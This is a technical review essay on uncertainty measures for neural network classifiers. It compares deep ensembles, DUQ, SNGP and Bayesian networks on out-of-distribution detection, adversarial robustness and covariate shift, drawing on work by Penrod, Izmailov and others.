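"epistemic entropy" = −Σ_c *p̄*_c ln *p̄*_c, where *p̄*_c = (1/*M*) Σₘ *p*(*c* | *x*, θₘ)

KL uncertainty = (1/(*M*(*M* − 1))) Σ_{m≠m′} KL(*p*(· | *x*, θₘ) ‖ *p*(· | *x*, θₘ′))

Aleatoric entropy is the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions. "Epistemic entropy" is another name for predictive entropy, which is never smaller than aleatoric entropy. KL uncertainty averages the KL divergence over ordered pairs of members, because KL(*p* ‖ *q*) generally differs from KL(*q* ‖ *p*). An ensemble of 20 has 380 such pairs.

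A small experiment by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, shows why the name matters. They trained five networks on one-dimensional data with two labels. Inputs around −4 and 4 were ambiguous because both labels occurred there, while the interval from −2 to 2 was out-of-distribution. Mutual information was high only in that interval. Predictive entropy was high both there and at the ambiguous points, so it couldn't distinguish the two on its own. Mukhoti and colleagues add that standard benchmarks often hide this confusion because they contain little ambiguity. The misnaming therefore does little harm on clean MNIST digits. In a hospital, where many in-distribution scans are ambiguous, predictive entropy could flag familiar but difficult cases as unfamiliar.

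Penrod and colleagues proposed KL uncertainty because predictive entropy does not always reveal disagreement. The idea was not new: *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* cites earlier work that used the expected pairwise KL divergence to measure the diversity of an ensemble. It also shows that this quantity is never smaller than mutual information. For the earlier pair of members with predictions (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), mutual information is 0.637, while the expected KL divergence between two random draws from the pair is 2.25. (The formula above gives 4.50, because it leaves out each member's comparison with itself.)

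The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have a looser meaning for DUQ and SNGP. An ambiguous input to DUQ should fall between two centroids. But Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the kernel decays exponentially with distance, so the input can seem as far from both centroids as an unfamiliar one does. They also argue that random logits separate the two kinds of uncertainty only if the model includes the covariance between classes, which SNGP leaves out.

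### Results on out-of-distribution inputs

On the half moons, only DUQ and SNGP reliably assigned high uncertainty to the OOD clusters. Both had strongly curved decision boundaries and high uncertainty everywhere outside the crescents. The other four models' uncertainty also rose outside the data, but only near a simpler boundary, so they could still make confident predictions for a cluster far from both the data and the boundary.

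Earlier studies had already reported this contrast. In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the members of a deep ensemble separate the crescents with nearly the same diagonal line, so the ensemble is certain almost everywhere except along that line. Liu and colleagues found that, of the network-based methods they tried on the half moons, only SNGP became more uncertain farther from the data. Penrod and colleagues took their settings for DUQ and the ensemble from van Amersfoort and colleagues, so this part of their study is closer to a replication than an independent discovery.

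DUQ's success on the half moons also depended on its settings. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that without the gradient penalty, DUQ was certain even very far from the data. They also had to choose a small length scale, between 0.05 and 0.5. The length scale made no difference to accuracy, so accuracy on familiar points could not have guided that choice.

On MNIST, all six models were more uncertain about clothing than about digits, and whether a model was single-pass didn't explain the differences between them. The result on the line fell between these two. The ensemble's members all separated the clusters, but their boundaries crossed the line at different angles, so the members disagreed about points above and below it. SWAG, the Bayesian network and dropout showed the same effect more weakly. DUQ had a single boundary and was confident only near the data.

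The weaker effect was also unstable. Penrod and colleagues trained dropout twice on the line, changing only the random seed, and got visibly different boundaries and uncertainty maps. They report that SWAG and the Bayesian network also varied greatly between runs. Their explanation is that the clusters allow many probable boundaries, so the loss has many minima, and each of these methods explores only the area around one. They expected a smoother loss surface on MNIST, and results there were more stable. But they didn't measure the loss surface on either dataset, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

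The evidence on OOD inputs consists of plots and maps of uncertainty. Penrod and colleagues cite a table in support of DUQ's and SNGP's sensitivity, but both their tables concern adversarial robustness, and they report no AUROC or FPR@95 for any model. High average uncertainty on OOD inputs doesn't guarantee good detection. If every digit had a predictive entropy of about 0.1 nats, a quarter of the clothing pictures had 2 nats, and the rest scored like digits, the clothing would average 0.575 nats. That is nearly six times the digits' average, but the AUROC would be only 0.625.

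### Accuracy under attack

The attacker in these experiments could see a model's predictions but not its weights. Penrod and colleagues therefore trained a second, ordinary network, the proxy, to imitate the predictions of the target model. They then searched for a harmful change δ to each input by projected gradient descent, repeating the step

δ ← *P*(δ + α ∇_δ *L*(*f*_p(*x* + δ), *ŷ*))

where *f*_p is the proxy, *ŷ* is the target's prediction and α is the step size. Each step moves the input in the direction that raises the proxy's loss fastest. The projection *P* shrinks the change if its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all coordinates, exceeds a limit ε. Finally, they gave the altered inputs to the target model.

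| Model | Half moons: accuracy under attack | MNIST: accuracy under attack | MNIST: proxy's accuracy | MNIST: average L2 norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 39.9% | 90.2% | 5.9% | 2.70 |
| Deep ensemble | 39.6% | 85.9% | 3.5% | 10.92 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.9% | 90.4% | 6.8% | 3.30 |
| SWAG | 39.6% | 37.8% | 8.5% | 12.41 |
| DUQ | 30.6% | 43.5% | 2.2% | 8.74 |
| SNGP | 36.2% | 85.5% | 3.5% | 4.18 |

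Every model did worse than chance on the half moons, where accuracy ranged from 30.6% to 39.9%. On MNIST, accuracy varied far more, from 37.8% for SWAG to 90.4% for dropout. Penrod and colleagues attribute the difference to the freedom models have off the manifold. An ensemble's members have varied boundaries there, so a change that crosses one member's boundary may leave the input on the correct side of the others, whereas DUQ has only one boundary to cross.

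This explanation fits the paper's examples, the deep ensemble and DUQ, but it doesn't obviously fit SWAG and SNGP. SWAG averaged 30 networks but had the lowest accuracy on MNIST, while SNGP, a single network with random logits, did almost as well as the ensemble. SWAG's samples, which come from one basin, may have had nearly the same boundary, but the attacks also differed in size.

Penrod and colleagues adjusted the attack on each model so that it fooled every proxy to a similar degree. On MNIST, this required changes of very different sizes, with average norms from 2.70 for the Bayesian network to 12.41 for SWAG. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, these norms correspond to changes of about 0.10 and 0.44 per pixel, and the larger change is substantial if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The three models with the smallest changes all kept at least 85% accuracy, and two of the three with the largest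 fell below 45%.

The deep ensemble's result is the most convincing in the table because it kept 85.9% accuracy under changes larger than those that reduced DUQ to 43.5%. The high scores of dropout, the Bayesian network and SNGP are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how these models would have done under changes three or four times as large.

The test would not have been entirely fair even with changes of equal size, because each model had its own proxy. After the attack, the dropout model's proxy had an accuracy of 6.8%, while the dropout model itself still had 90.4%, so changes designed to fool the proxy often failed to fool the model. A model can therefore score well because its proxy, an ordinary network, imitates it badly, even if a better attack could easily fool it. The tables also omit each model's accuracy on unaltered inputs and the range across random seeds, although the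 seed strongly affected the results on the line.

The half-moons attack had a limit ε of 0.6, which may be larger than the gap between the two crescents. In the version of the dataset that comes with the software library scikit-learn, the crescents are only 0.5 apart at their closest points before noise is added. If Penrod and colleagues used this version, as van Amersfoort and colleagues did, the attack could move some points onto the other crescent. Their original labels would then no longer be clearly correct, and a model that had learned the data well would be marked wrong. The low scores may therefore reflect the size of the attack relative to the gap, so they don't show that full-dimensional data make models fragile.

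For the line, Penrod and colleagues did not search for harmful changes but shifted each point by a random amount with mean ε, in a random direction either along the line or at right angles to it. Under shifts off the line, the models differed much as they had on MNIST, although the results varied for the methods sensitive to random restarts. Shifts along the line reduced the accuracy of all six models to a similar extent. But a point that moves along the line can enter a cluster of the other class, and any accurate classifier should then change its answer. One would therefore expect six classifiers that had all learned the task to be similarly vulnerable along the line.

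### Whether co-dimension explains the differences

The MNIST and half-moons experiments differ not only in co-dimension but also in the number of pixels or coordinates, the number of classes, the type of network, and how Penrod and colleagues chose the OOD inputs. Any of these differences could explain why the ensemble was uncertain about clothing and confident about a distant cluster in the plane. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had offered a different explanation, that the ensemble fails on the half moons because the data are so simple and low-dimensional that all its members generalise in the same way. They suspected that more complex data allow members to differ more while still fitting the training set, which would account for the ensemble's better results on photographs.

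The line is a better comparison, because it lies in a two-dimensional space like the half moons, and each method used the same network architecture on both datasets. But the line also has a smaller linear span, because only its horizontal coordinate varies. The half moons vary along both coordinates, so training on them gives the network some information about each. The experiment therefore can't separate an effect of co-dimension from an effect of a direction in which the data don't vary. The distinction matters for images, because they lie on or near curved manifolds, and the dimension of a curved manifold's linear span can be much higher than its intrinsic dimension.

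A simple experiment, training the six models on half moons at several noise levels including zero, could have helped to separate the two. The scikit-learn program that generates the half moons places the points exactly on two arcs and adds random scatter only if the user asks for it. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024), for example, uses a noise level of 0.1. Penrod and colleagues give no noise level. Without noise, the half moons would have co-dimension one, the same as the line, but would still vary along both axes. Varying the noise would therefore change the co-dimension but not the span or the general layout. If the ensemble still made confident predictions about distant points when there was no noise, co-dimension would be an unlikely explanation.

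An ensemble can sometimes detect OOD inputs even when the co-dimension is zero, meaning that the data have the same dimension as the input space. In the experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, the data were one-dimensional in a one-dimensional space, so there were no off-manifold directions, but the five networks' predictions still differed in the interval without data. A gap between groups of training points can leave the boundary free to move.

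Penrod and colleagues' main finding is that models that succeed on low-dimensional manifolds may fail when the co-dimension is zero, "and vice versa". The ensemble's behaviour on OOD inputs matches the first claim. The reverse has little support, because no method succeeded at a task on the half moons and then failed at the same task on MNIST. DUQ and SNGP, the two models that succeeded with OOD inputs on the half moons, also became uncertain on Fashion-MNIST. DUQ had low accuracy under attack on MNIST, but on the half moons its accuracy under attack was the lowest of any method.

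The experiments show that an ensemble can be confident about distant points on one small dataset and uncertain about them on another, and that the second dataset has an unused direction. Co-dimension is plausibly an important cause of the difference, on images as well as in the plane, but the study doesn't test its effect in isolation.

### The advice on choosing a measure

The paper's recommendations go beyond its results. Penrod and colleagues recommend DUQ and SNGP for data that fill the input space. With any other model, they suggest KL uncertainty for OOD inputs, which tend to fall where the members disagree, and aleatoric entropy for adversarial examples, which tend to fall near the decision boundary. However, they recommend KL uncertainty only as the best of the three measures, and the four models it applies to detected OOD inputs poorly on the half moons.

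For data on a low-dimensional manifold, Penrod and colleagues' recommendations don't match their analysis. They write in the analysis that KL uncertainty and predictive entropy are generally better for both OOD inputs and adversarial examples, because both are likely to lie off the manifold. But in the conclusion they recommend KL uncertainty for adversarial images and aleatoric entropy for OOD images, which they describe there as on-manifold.

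The two statements may refer to different manifolds. A picture of a shirt lies off the manifold of handwritten digits, but it may lie on a larger manifold of natural-looking images. A network trained on digits has been given examples from only the first manifold, so the paper needs to justify calling the shirt on-manifold, and it doesn't. A reader choosing a measure for OOD images would get opposite answers from the two passages.

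Other studies don't settle which passage is right. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) supports the conclusion. It trained ensembles on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs and found that mutual information detected most OOD images poorly, while the members' average entropy did well. It attributes this to a limit on entropy rather than to manifolds. Predictive entropy over 200 classes can't exceed ln 200, about 5.3 nats, so an average member entropy of 4 nats leaves at most 1.3 for mutual information. Members can therefore disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of adversarially selected OOD images, on which mutual information did best, probably because the images make individual members more confident.

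*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found mutual information to be the best of three measures of epistemic uncertainty with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, with similar results for ImageNet and a collection of food photographs. It compared only epistemic measures, so this doesn't contradict the success of average entropy. The choice of measure sometimes makes little difference. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.977 on house numbers and mutual information had 0.972. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the figures were 0.901 and 0.909. The preferred measure varies even though all of these familiar datasets are photographs, so knowing that the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold isn't enough to choose one.

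The strongest claim in the conclusion is that the ability to detect OOD or adversarial inputs through uncertainty is "generally assured" on low-dimensional manifolds such as those of natural images. For adversarial examples, Penrod and colleagues report how often the models classified altered inputs correctly, but not how often a threshold on uncertainty would have detected the ones they misclassified. For OOD images, they rely on only one pair of datasets in one direction, with digits as the familiar data and clothing as the unfamiliar.

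van Amersfoort and colleagues had already published results for the opposite direction. They trained on clothing and used digits as the OOD images, a pair they chose because it was known to be difficult. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, but an ensemble of five networks reached only 0.861, barely better than a single network's 0.843. At 0.861, the ensemble ranks a random digit as less unusual than a random garment about 14% of the time. Both datasets consist of images with 784 pixels, and the claim should hold for both.

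## Why do directions absent from the training data matter?

The line dataset in the 2022 comparison barely varies in one direction, and the ensemble's members disagreed about points that departed from the data in that direction. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) had already worked out what a network learns about such a direction, while trying to explain a surprising result. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, which people can still recognise, a Bayesian network sampled by HMC reached an accuracy of 44%, while an ordinary MAP network with the same architecture reached 69%. On unaltered photographs, the Bayesian network was better by more than 5%. The result was surprising because HMC is the most faithful approximation to the posterior that researchers have, so one would expect its accuracy to fall less than a single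 network's.

### The dead-pixel argument

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, and some pixels near the border are black, with a brightness of zero, in every training image. Izmailov and colleagues call these dead pixels. In a fully connected network, where every hidden unit receives every pixel, unit *j* of the first layer computes

*h*ⱼ = ReLU(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)

where ReLU is a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If pixel *k* is dead, the term *w*ₖⱼ*x*ₖ is zero whatever the value of *w*ₖⱼ. Changing this weight changes no prediction on the training set, so the data contain no information about it.

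Lemma 1 in the paper states the consequence for the posterior. Suppose that the prior treats *w*ₖⱼ as independent of all the other weights, *W*′. The probability of the training labels depends only on *W*′, so Bayes' theorem gives

*p*(*W* | *D*) = [*p*(*D* | *W*′) *p*(*W*′) / *Z*] × *p*(*w*ₖⱼ)

where *Z* is a constant. The bracket is the posterior for the other weights, and the last factor is simply the prior. After 60,000 digits, the posterior for *w*ₖⱼ is exactly what it was before the first.

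The MAP solution takes the most probable value of each factor, so it sets *w*ₖⱼ to zero if the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. In a network sampled from the posterior, *w*ₖⱼ is a random draw from the prior. The two networks can behave alike on every training image because the pixel is zero in all of them. But if noise brightens the pixel in a test image, the MAP network's output does not change, whereas the sampled network adds the pixel's brightness times a random number to each hidden unit.

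The paper also works out what happens as the pixel gets brighter and brighter. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the random term eventually outweighs everything else. Beyond some brightness, the class that a sampled network predicts depends only on its random weights, and no longer on the digit. (The formal version assumes that the other weights are bounded and that the random ones favour some class by a clear margin.)

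### From one pixel to any flat subspace

Dead pixels would be easy to remove. Proposition 2 covers a much wider case, in which no single input is constant but some combination of inputs is. If two sensors always give the same reading in training, for example, then *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always zero although both readings vary. In general, suppose that every training input satisfies

Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = *c*₀

for some fixed coefficients, scaled so that their squares, including that of *c*₀, add up to one. The data then lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. Suppose also that the first layer's weights and offsets have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance α². For each hidden unit, the proposition concerns the combination

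*w*_c = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ − *c*₀*b*ⱼ

Suppose all the training inputs lie in the subspace Σ*c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = *c*₀. The data then don't constrain the weight component along the direction absent from the inputs. The posterior of this component is the same as its prior, a Gaussian with variance α², while the MAP solution sets the component to zero. For a test input outside the subspace, the averaged Bayesian prediction therefore depends on how far Σ*c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is from *c*₀, and the MAP prediction does not.

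Izmailov and colleagues reduce this case to that of a dead pixel by rotating the axes. They first treat the offset *b*ⱼ as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, so that *c*₀ becomes one more coefficient. They then choose new axes, one of which points in the direction of the coefficients. Every training input has the coordinate zero along that axis, as at a dead pixel. Rotating the inputs and the weights together leaves the layer's output unchanged. Rotation also doesn't change a prior of independent Gaussians with equal variances, so Lemma 1 applies to the rotated weights. For the two sensors, the new coordinates are (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2, which varies, and (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2, which is zero until one of the sensors fails.

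Real measurements are rarely constant in any direction, but they can be nearly constant. A Bayesian linear regression, whose posterior has an exact formula, shows how near is near enough. Suppose that *n* training inputs have a standard deviation of *s* in some direction, uncorrelated with the others and with an average of zero, and that the labels contain noise of variance σ². The posterior variance of the weight in that direction is

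1 / (1/α² + *ns*²/σ²)

With 50,000 examples and both α and σ equal to 1, a direction along which the data have a standard deviation of 0.001 keeps a posterior variance of 0.95, nearly all of the prior variance. A standard deviation of 0.1 reduces it to 0.002. How much the data constrain a direction therefore depends on both the number of examples and their spread along it.

### Tests on digits and photographs

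To check the proposition, Izmailov and colleagues computed the principal components of MNIST, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. They projected the first-layer weights of a fully connected network onto these directions. Along the components with the lowest variance, the weights in the HMC samples followed the prior almost exactly, and the weights in the MAP solution were close to zero.

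They then added noise to the test digits along either the 50 components with the highest variance or the 50 with the lowest. The two networks were similarly robust to noise along the high-variance components. Noise along the low-variance components hardly affected the MAP network but did considerable damage to the Bayesian one. This is the best evidence in the paper for its explanation, because the two kinds of noise differ only in direction. Ordinary corruptions change an image in many directions at once, and the results for them are less tidy:

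| Test digits | MAP | HMC | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

According to the paper, the variational network should suffer less than HMC because an unconstrained direction usually runs diagonally across many weights, and independent Gaussians understate the spread along a diagonal. A dead pixel is an exception, because each of its weights is unconstrained on its own and the variational Gaussian can match the prior there. But extra brightness presumably lights up the dead pixels too, and on that corruption the variational network beat even the MAP solution. The theory doesn't predict this result, so it can't fully explain how these networks respond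 to corruption.

It also implies that Bayesian networks should do badly when training data are scarce. Fifty images span a flat subspace of at most 49 dimensions, which leaves at least 735 of MNIST's 784 directions unconstrained. With 50 training images, the Bayesian network reached 53.4% accuracy and the MAP network 66.4%. With 1,000 images, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%.

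Insufficient sampling seems unlikely to have caused the failures. When Izmailov and colleagues raised the number of HMC samples from 100 to 1,200, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point under most corruptions, and by about three at most. None of the other priors they tried solved the problem, and results were particularly poor under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog. Most of these experiments used small networks because HMC requires so much computation. The 44% and 69% figures come from the group's earlier work with a 20-layer network.

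### The first layer determines which directions count

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. The input to a 5 by 5 filter is therefore always a 5 by 5 patch of pixels. Izmailov and colleagues extend their result to convolutional layers by replacing the training images with the set of all their patches. If all these patches satisfy the same linear equation, the posterior for the corresponding combination of filter weights equals the prior.

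Shifting a digit towards the edge of the frame makes it cover pixels that were dead in training, which a fully connected Bayesian network multiplies by random weights. A convolutional network receives the same patches as before in new positions, and the paper reports that a convolutional Bayesian network was very robust to shifts. Whether a shift involves an unseen direction can therefore depend on the architecture, even with the same training data. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction for both kinds of network. For a convolutional first layer on MNIST, the relevant space has 25 dimensions, not 784, so the co-dimension of the images is not the relevant number.

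Changes in brightness damaged convolutional networks for a different reason. On MNIST, a convolutional Bayesian network with a Laplace prior (which favours weights near zero but allows occasional large ones) guessed at random when the digits were brightened or covered in fog, while a deep ensemble of ten networks kept an accuracy above 90%. Adding a constant *c* to every pixel adds *c* times the sum of a filter's weights to each of the filter's outputs. If this product is a large negative number, the ReLU sets all the outputs to zero and the filter's information is lost. Training patches already vary in overall brightness, since those inside a pen stroke are much brighter than background patches, so the corruption probably moves patches too far in a familiar direction rather than in an unseen one.

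### Disagreement in a two-coordinate example

The 2021 paper is about accuracy, but the same random weights affect the detection of unusual inputs. A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how. Suppose that it gives class 1 the logit

logit = 4*x*₁ + *wx*₂

and that every training input has *x*₂ = 0, so the data say nothing about *w*. Three members of an ensemble have *w* = −1, 0 and 1. The table gives the probability of class 1 for a familiar input and for one that lies off the line.

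| | At (1, 0) | At (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Member with *w* = −1 | 0.982 | 0.269 |
| Member with *w* = 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Member with *w* = 1 | 0.982 | 0.9999 |
| Average | 0.982 | 0.750 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.34 |

The members give the same outputs on the training data but disagree strongly at (1, 5), so a threshold on mutual information can flag that input. If weight decay had driven *w* to zero in every member, all three would give 0.982 at both (1, 5) and (1, 5,000), and no measure computed from their outputs could flag either input. An ensemble detects departures in an unseen direction only if its members have different weights for that direction.

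### Why some ensembles disagree off the line

The two studies appear to conflict about directions absent from the training data. Penrod and colleagues saw ensembles disagree above and below the line, but Izmailov and colleagues explain the robustness of deep ensembles by describing them as averages of approximate MAP solutions, whose outputs should not depend on such directions at all. Neither paper resolves this conflict. The explanation below is an inference from their published training settings, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

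An ensemble member starts from random weights. If a weight has no effect on the training predictions, the slope of the loss with respect to it is zero, and only weight decay can change it. With a learning rate η and a weight decay λ, each step of plain SGD multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. Given enough steps, it shrinks to zero, which is the MAP value. If training stops much earlier, or uses no weight decay, the weight keeps its random starting value, which differs between members.

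For their MNIST ensemble, Penrod and colleagues list a learning rate and a weight decay of 0.00001 each, batches of 32 images and five epochs. With 60,000 training images, this makes 9,375 steps. Each step shrinks a weight that the data don't constrain by one part in ten billion, for a total of about one part in a million. Their optimiser also used momentum, which carries over part of each previous step and can make the steps effectively about ten times as large. Even so, the weight would lose only about 0.001% of its value, and halving it would take roughly 370,000 epochs. For the ensemble trained on the line, they list no weight decay, so the members' weights for the vertical coordinate may have stayed close to their initial values.

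Izmailov and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 100. This weight decay probably applies to a loss summed over the training set, since it matches their Gaussian prior with a variance of 1/100. If so, it is equivalent to about 0.0017 for a loss averaged over the 60,000 images, which is more than a hundred times the value in the 2022 comparison. Their networks would then have come much closer to the MAP solution in the unseen directions than the networks in that comparison did.

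Another of their experiments supports this account. They trained fully connected networks without weight decay, starting from weights drawn uniformly between −*b* and *b*, with *b* ranging from 0.001 to 1. The experiment did not measure disagreement, but smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most corruptions, as one would expect if the starting values persist in directions that the data do not constrain. Networks with ordinary starting values remained competitive without weight decay, which they attribute to those values already being small.

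The calculation shows that weight decay was negligible in the MNIST ensemble, but not how many combinations of weights were unconstrained or whether they caused the high uncertainty on clothing. That ensemble was convolutional, so patches matter more than dead pixels, and its members could also have differed in directions that the data do constrain. The ensemble trained on the line would provide a cleaner test. If the explanation is right, training it with substantial weight decay for long enough should make all its decision boundaries vertical and remove the disagreement above and below the line.

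Proposition 2 implies that networks drawn from an exact posterior disagree plenty off the line, but Penrod and colleagues found less disagreement for their HMC network than for the ensemble. They limited the sampler to a "max tree depth" of 5, which normally allows about 30 small steps between samples. Izmailov and colleagues took 10,000 for their fully connected networks. A short trajectory may hardly change the weights that the data don't constrain, so the sampled networks would be more alike than networks drawn from the exact posterior. The choice of prior could also have reduced the disagreement.

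### Detection against accuracy

In the two-coordinate example, disagreement appears to do little harm. Positive and negative values of *w* balance out, so the average prediction at (1, 5) still favours class 1. Izmailov and colleagues prove the equivalent result for Bayesian linear regression. If an input moves off the data's subspace by a vector **v**, the prediction changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance **v**ᵀ**Σ**₀**v**, where **Σ**₀ is the prior covariance. The uncertainty rises and the average prediction stays the same, as one would want from an uncertainty-aware model.

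A ReLU upsets the balance because it passes on positive sums and blocks negative ones. Take a small network with

logit = 4 ReLU(*x*₁ + *wx*₂) + 4 ReLU(*x*₁ + *vx*₂) − 4

and suppose that class 0 has *x*₁ = 0 in training, class 1 has *x*₁ = 1, and *x*₂ is always zero. The logits on the training data are then −4 and 4, whatever *w* and *v* are. Let four members have the four possible combinations of *w* = ±1 and *v* = ±1. At (0, 5), the member with two negative weights has a logit of −4 and gives class 1 a probability of 0.018. In each of the others at least one ReLU passes on a value of 5, so the logit is at least 16 and the probability of class 1 is practically 1. The average is 0.75.

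If the true label is still class 0, the ensemble now misclassifies the input, although its mutual information of 0.53 nats would flag the input as unusual. Members with *w* = *v* = 0 would have classified the input correctly and not flagged it. The random weights that help with detection also caused the wrong prediction.

Which outcome is better depends on what *x*₂ = 5 means. If it is stray light at the edge of a photograph, the covariate shift is harmless and the network should predict as usual. If it marks an object from a class the network was never taught, the network should flag the input as unusual. The training data can't be used to tell these cases apart, because *x*₂ never varied in them, so someone has to decide from other knowledge. The choice of weight decay or prior determines how the network responds, even if nobody intended it to.

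For images that remain clearly recognisable, Izmailov and colleagues reject the defence that a Bayesian network should only detect unusual inputs and not classify them. They argue that a good measure of uncertainty should not treat a slightly noisy picture as a complete unknown. They add that earlier work found deep ensembles better than single networks at both detection and accuracy under shift, so detection and accuracy need not conflict in practice. Part of the ensembles' advantage may come from diversity in directions that the data do constrain, which does not reduce accuracy under shift.

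The paper's results on probability quality were mixed. With small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network gave the correct labels higher probability than the MAP network on average, and its confidence was closer to its accuracy. It did much worse than the ensemble on both measures under severe corruption, and worse than the MAP network too on heavily pixelated images. These experiments concern covariate shift, and the paper doesn't report how well random weights detect new classes, so the benefit to detection is inferred from the mechanism, not measured.

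### Priors that favour one side

To recover the lost accuracy, Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. It gives the weights of the first layer the distribution

*p*(*w*) = *N*(0, α**Σ** + ε**I**)

where **Σ** is now the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a principal component in which the data have variance *s*², the prior variance of the weights is α*s*² + ε. In a direction without any variation only ε remains, so even a random draw from the prior is close to zero.

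EmpCov raised the accuracy of a convolutional Bayesian network on noisy MNIST digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with brightness or fog, presumably because brightness varies a lot between patches, so the prior leaves the corresponding weights free. A second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights small, substantially improved accuracy on both corruptions. EmpCov also assumes that high-variance directions are the useful ones. The paper tested this assumption on a version of MNIST in which ten pixels revealed the label during training but not afterwards. These pixels dominated the largest principal components, and EmpCov reduced the accuracy of a fully connected network from 90.8% to 87.0%.

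Across the main experiments, EmpCov made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, but no better. Wang and Aitchison (2022) call this surprising in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, because Bayesian networks were supposed to be more uncertain away from the training data. The example suggests that this happens because EmpCov improves accuracy by removing the random weights in unseen directions that made the network uncertain there. If *w* is −0.01, 0 and 0.01 instead of −1, 0 and 1, the three predictions at (1, 5) all lie between 0.981 and 0.983.

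Wang and Aitchison contrast EmpCov with a much older proposal, the Zellner g-prior, which uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. In a direction where the data have a variance of 0.01, EmpCov gives the weights a variance proportional to 0.01, while the g-prior gives them a variance proportional to 100. They suspect that the g-prior suits data whose informative features have very different scales, while EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions probably carry little information. For detection, the g-prior should produce strong disagreement after even a small step off the subspace, with a corresponding loss of accuracy. Wang and Aitchison did not test this.

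Their own method, ShiftMatch, leaves the prior alone and changes the test inputs. At each layer, it takes the activations for a batch of test images and transforms them so that their mean and covariance match those of the training set:

**H**′ = **H̃**_test **C**_test^−½ **C**_train^½ + **M**_train

Here **H̃**_test contains the test activations minus their mean, the two **C** matrices are covariances and **M**_train is the training mean. The transformation removes any extra variation in directions that were nearly constant in training. Because it leaves training inputs unchanged, it works with networks that have already been sampled, which saves considerable computation. According to Wang and Aitchison, each of the HMC samples they reused had taken an hour on 512 of Google's specialised processors.

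At the highest level of corruption on CIFAR-10, ShiftMatch improved accuracy by 24.6% for the HMC network and 12.4% for an ensemble. With ShiftMatch, the HMC network outperformed a plain ensemble, but ShiftMatch uses a batch of corrupted images that the plain ensemble did not have. The method also makes an unusual batch statistically resemble normal data, which could hide semantic shifts as well as harmless ones.

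### Unconstrained directions in deeper layers

Proposition 2 concerns only the first layer. More recent work finds that similar behaviour is common throughout large networks. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, use the term prior conformity for the tendency of a weight's posterior to resemble its prior. Their argument approximates the posterior near a good solution by a Gaussian with covariance

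(**J**ᵀ**ΥJ** + **I**/τ²)⁻¹

where τ² is the variance of the prior, **J** records how much each training output changes when each weight changes slightly, and **Υ** weights the outputs. In any direction that changes no training output, the first term vanishes and the covariance is τ²**I**, exactly that of the prior. Networks with more units than they need always have such directions. The approximation holds only near one solution, but Kobialka and colleagues supported it with up to 10 million posterior samples for some small networks. They found that these redundant directions became more common as networks grew.

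Individual weights in the middle layers looked much like draws from the prior, but those in the input and output layers did not. The mismatch in the input layer is consistent with Proposition 2, which concerns only combinations of input weights that the training data don't constrain. The middle-layer weights were still correlated with one another in complicated ways, so the network had learned something from the data.

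Prior conformity does not guarantee disagreement on unusual inputs. Some directions don't affect the training outputs because they don't affect any output. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit, including its offset, and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Two members that differ only in this way agree on every input. Detection needs directions that, like *w* in the example, change the outputs on other inputs but not on the training data. A count of redundant directions includes both these and the directions that affect no output.

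### Flat subspaces and curved manifolds

The proposition depends on the linear span of the data, not on their intrinsic dimension. It applies to a step off the straight line but not to a step off the thin arc or the half moons, because no linear combination of the coordinates is constant on those two. The span alone would therefore explain why the ensemble behaved differently on the line and the half moons in the 2022 comparison, without reference to co-dimension.

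Curved constraints on the inputs can matter for other architectures. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of a network that multiplies powers of its inputs, *f* = *x*₁^*w*₁ · *x*₂^*w*₂, instead of computing a weighted sum. Suppose all training inputs lie on the curve *x*₁*x*₂ = 1, with both coordinates positive. Adding the same number *t* to both weights multiplies the output by (*x*₁*x*₂)^*t*, which is 1 everywhere on the curve. The data therefore don't constrain this change to the weights, although they vary along both axes. Ordinary networks begin with weighted sums, so the constraints that matter for their first layer are linear.

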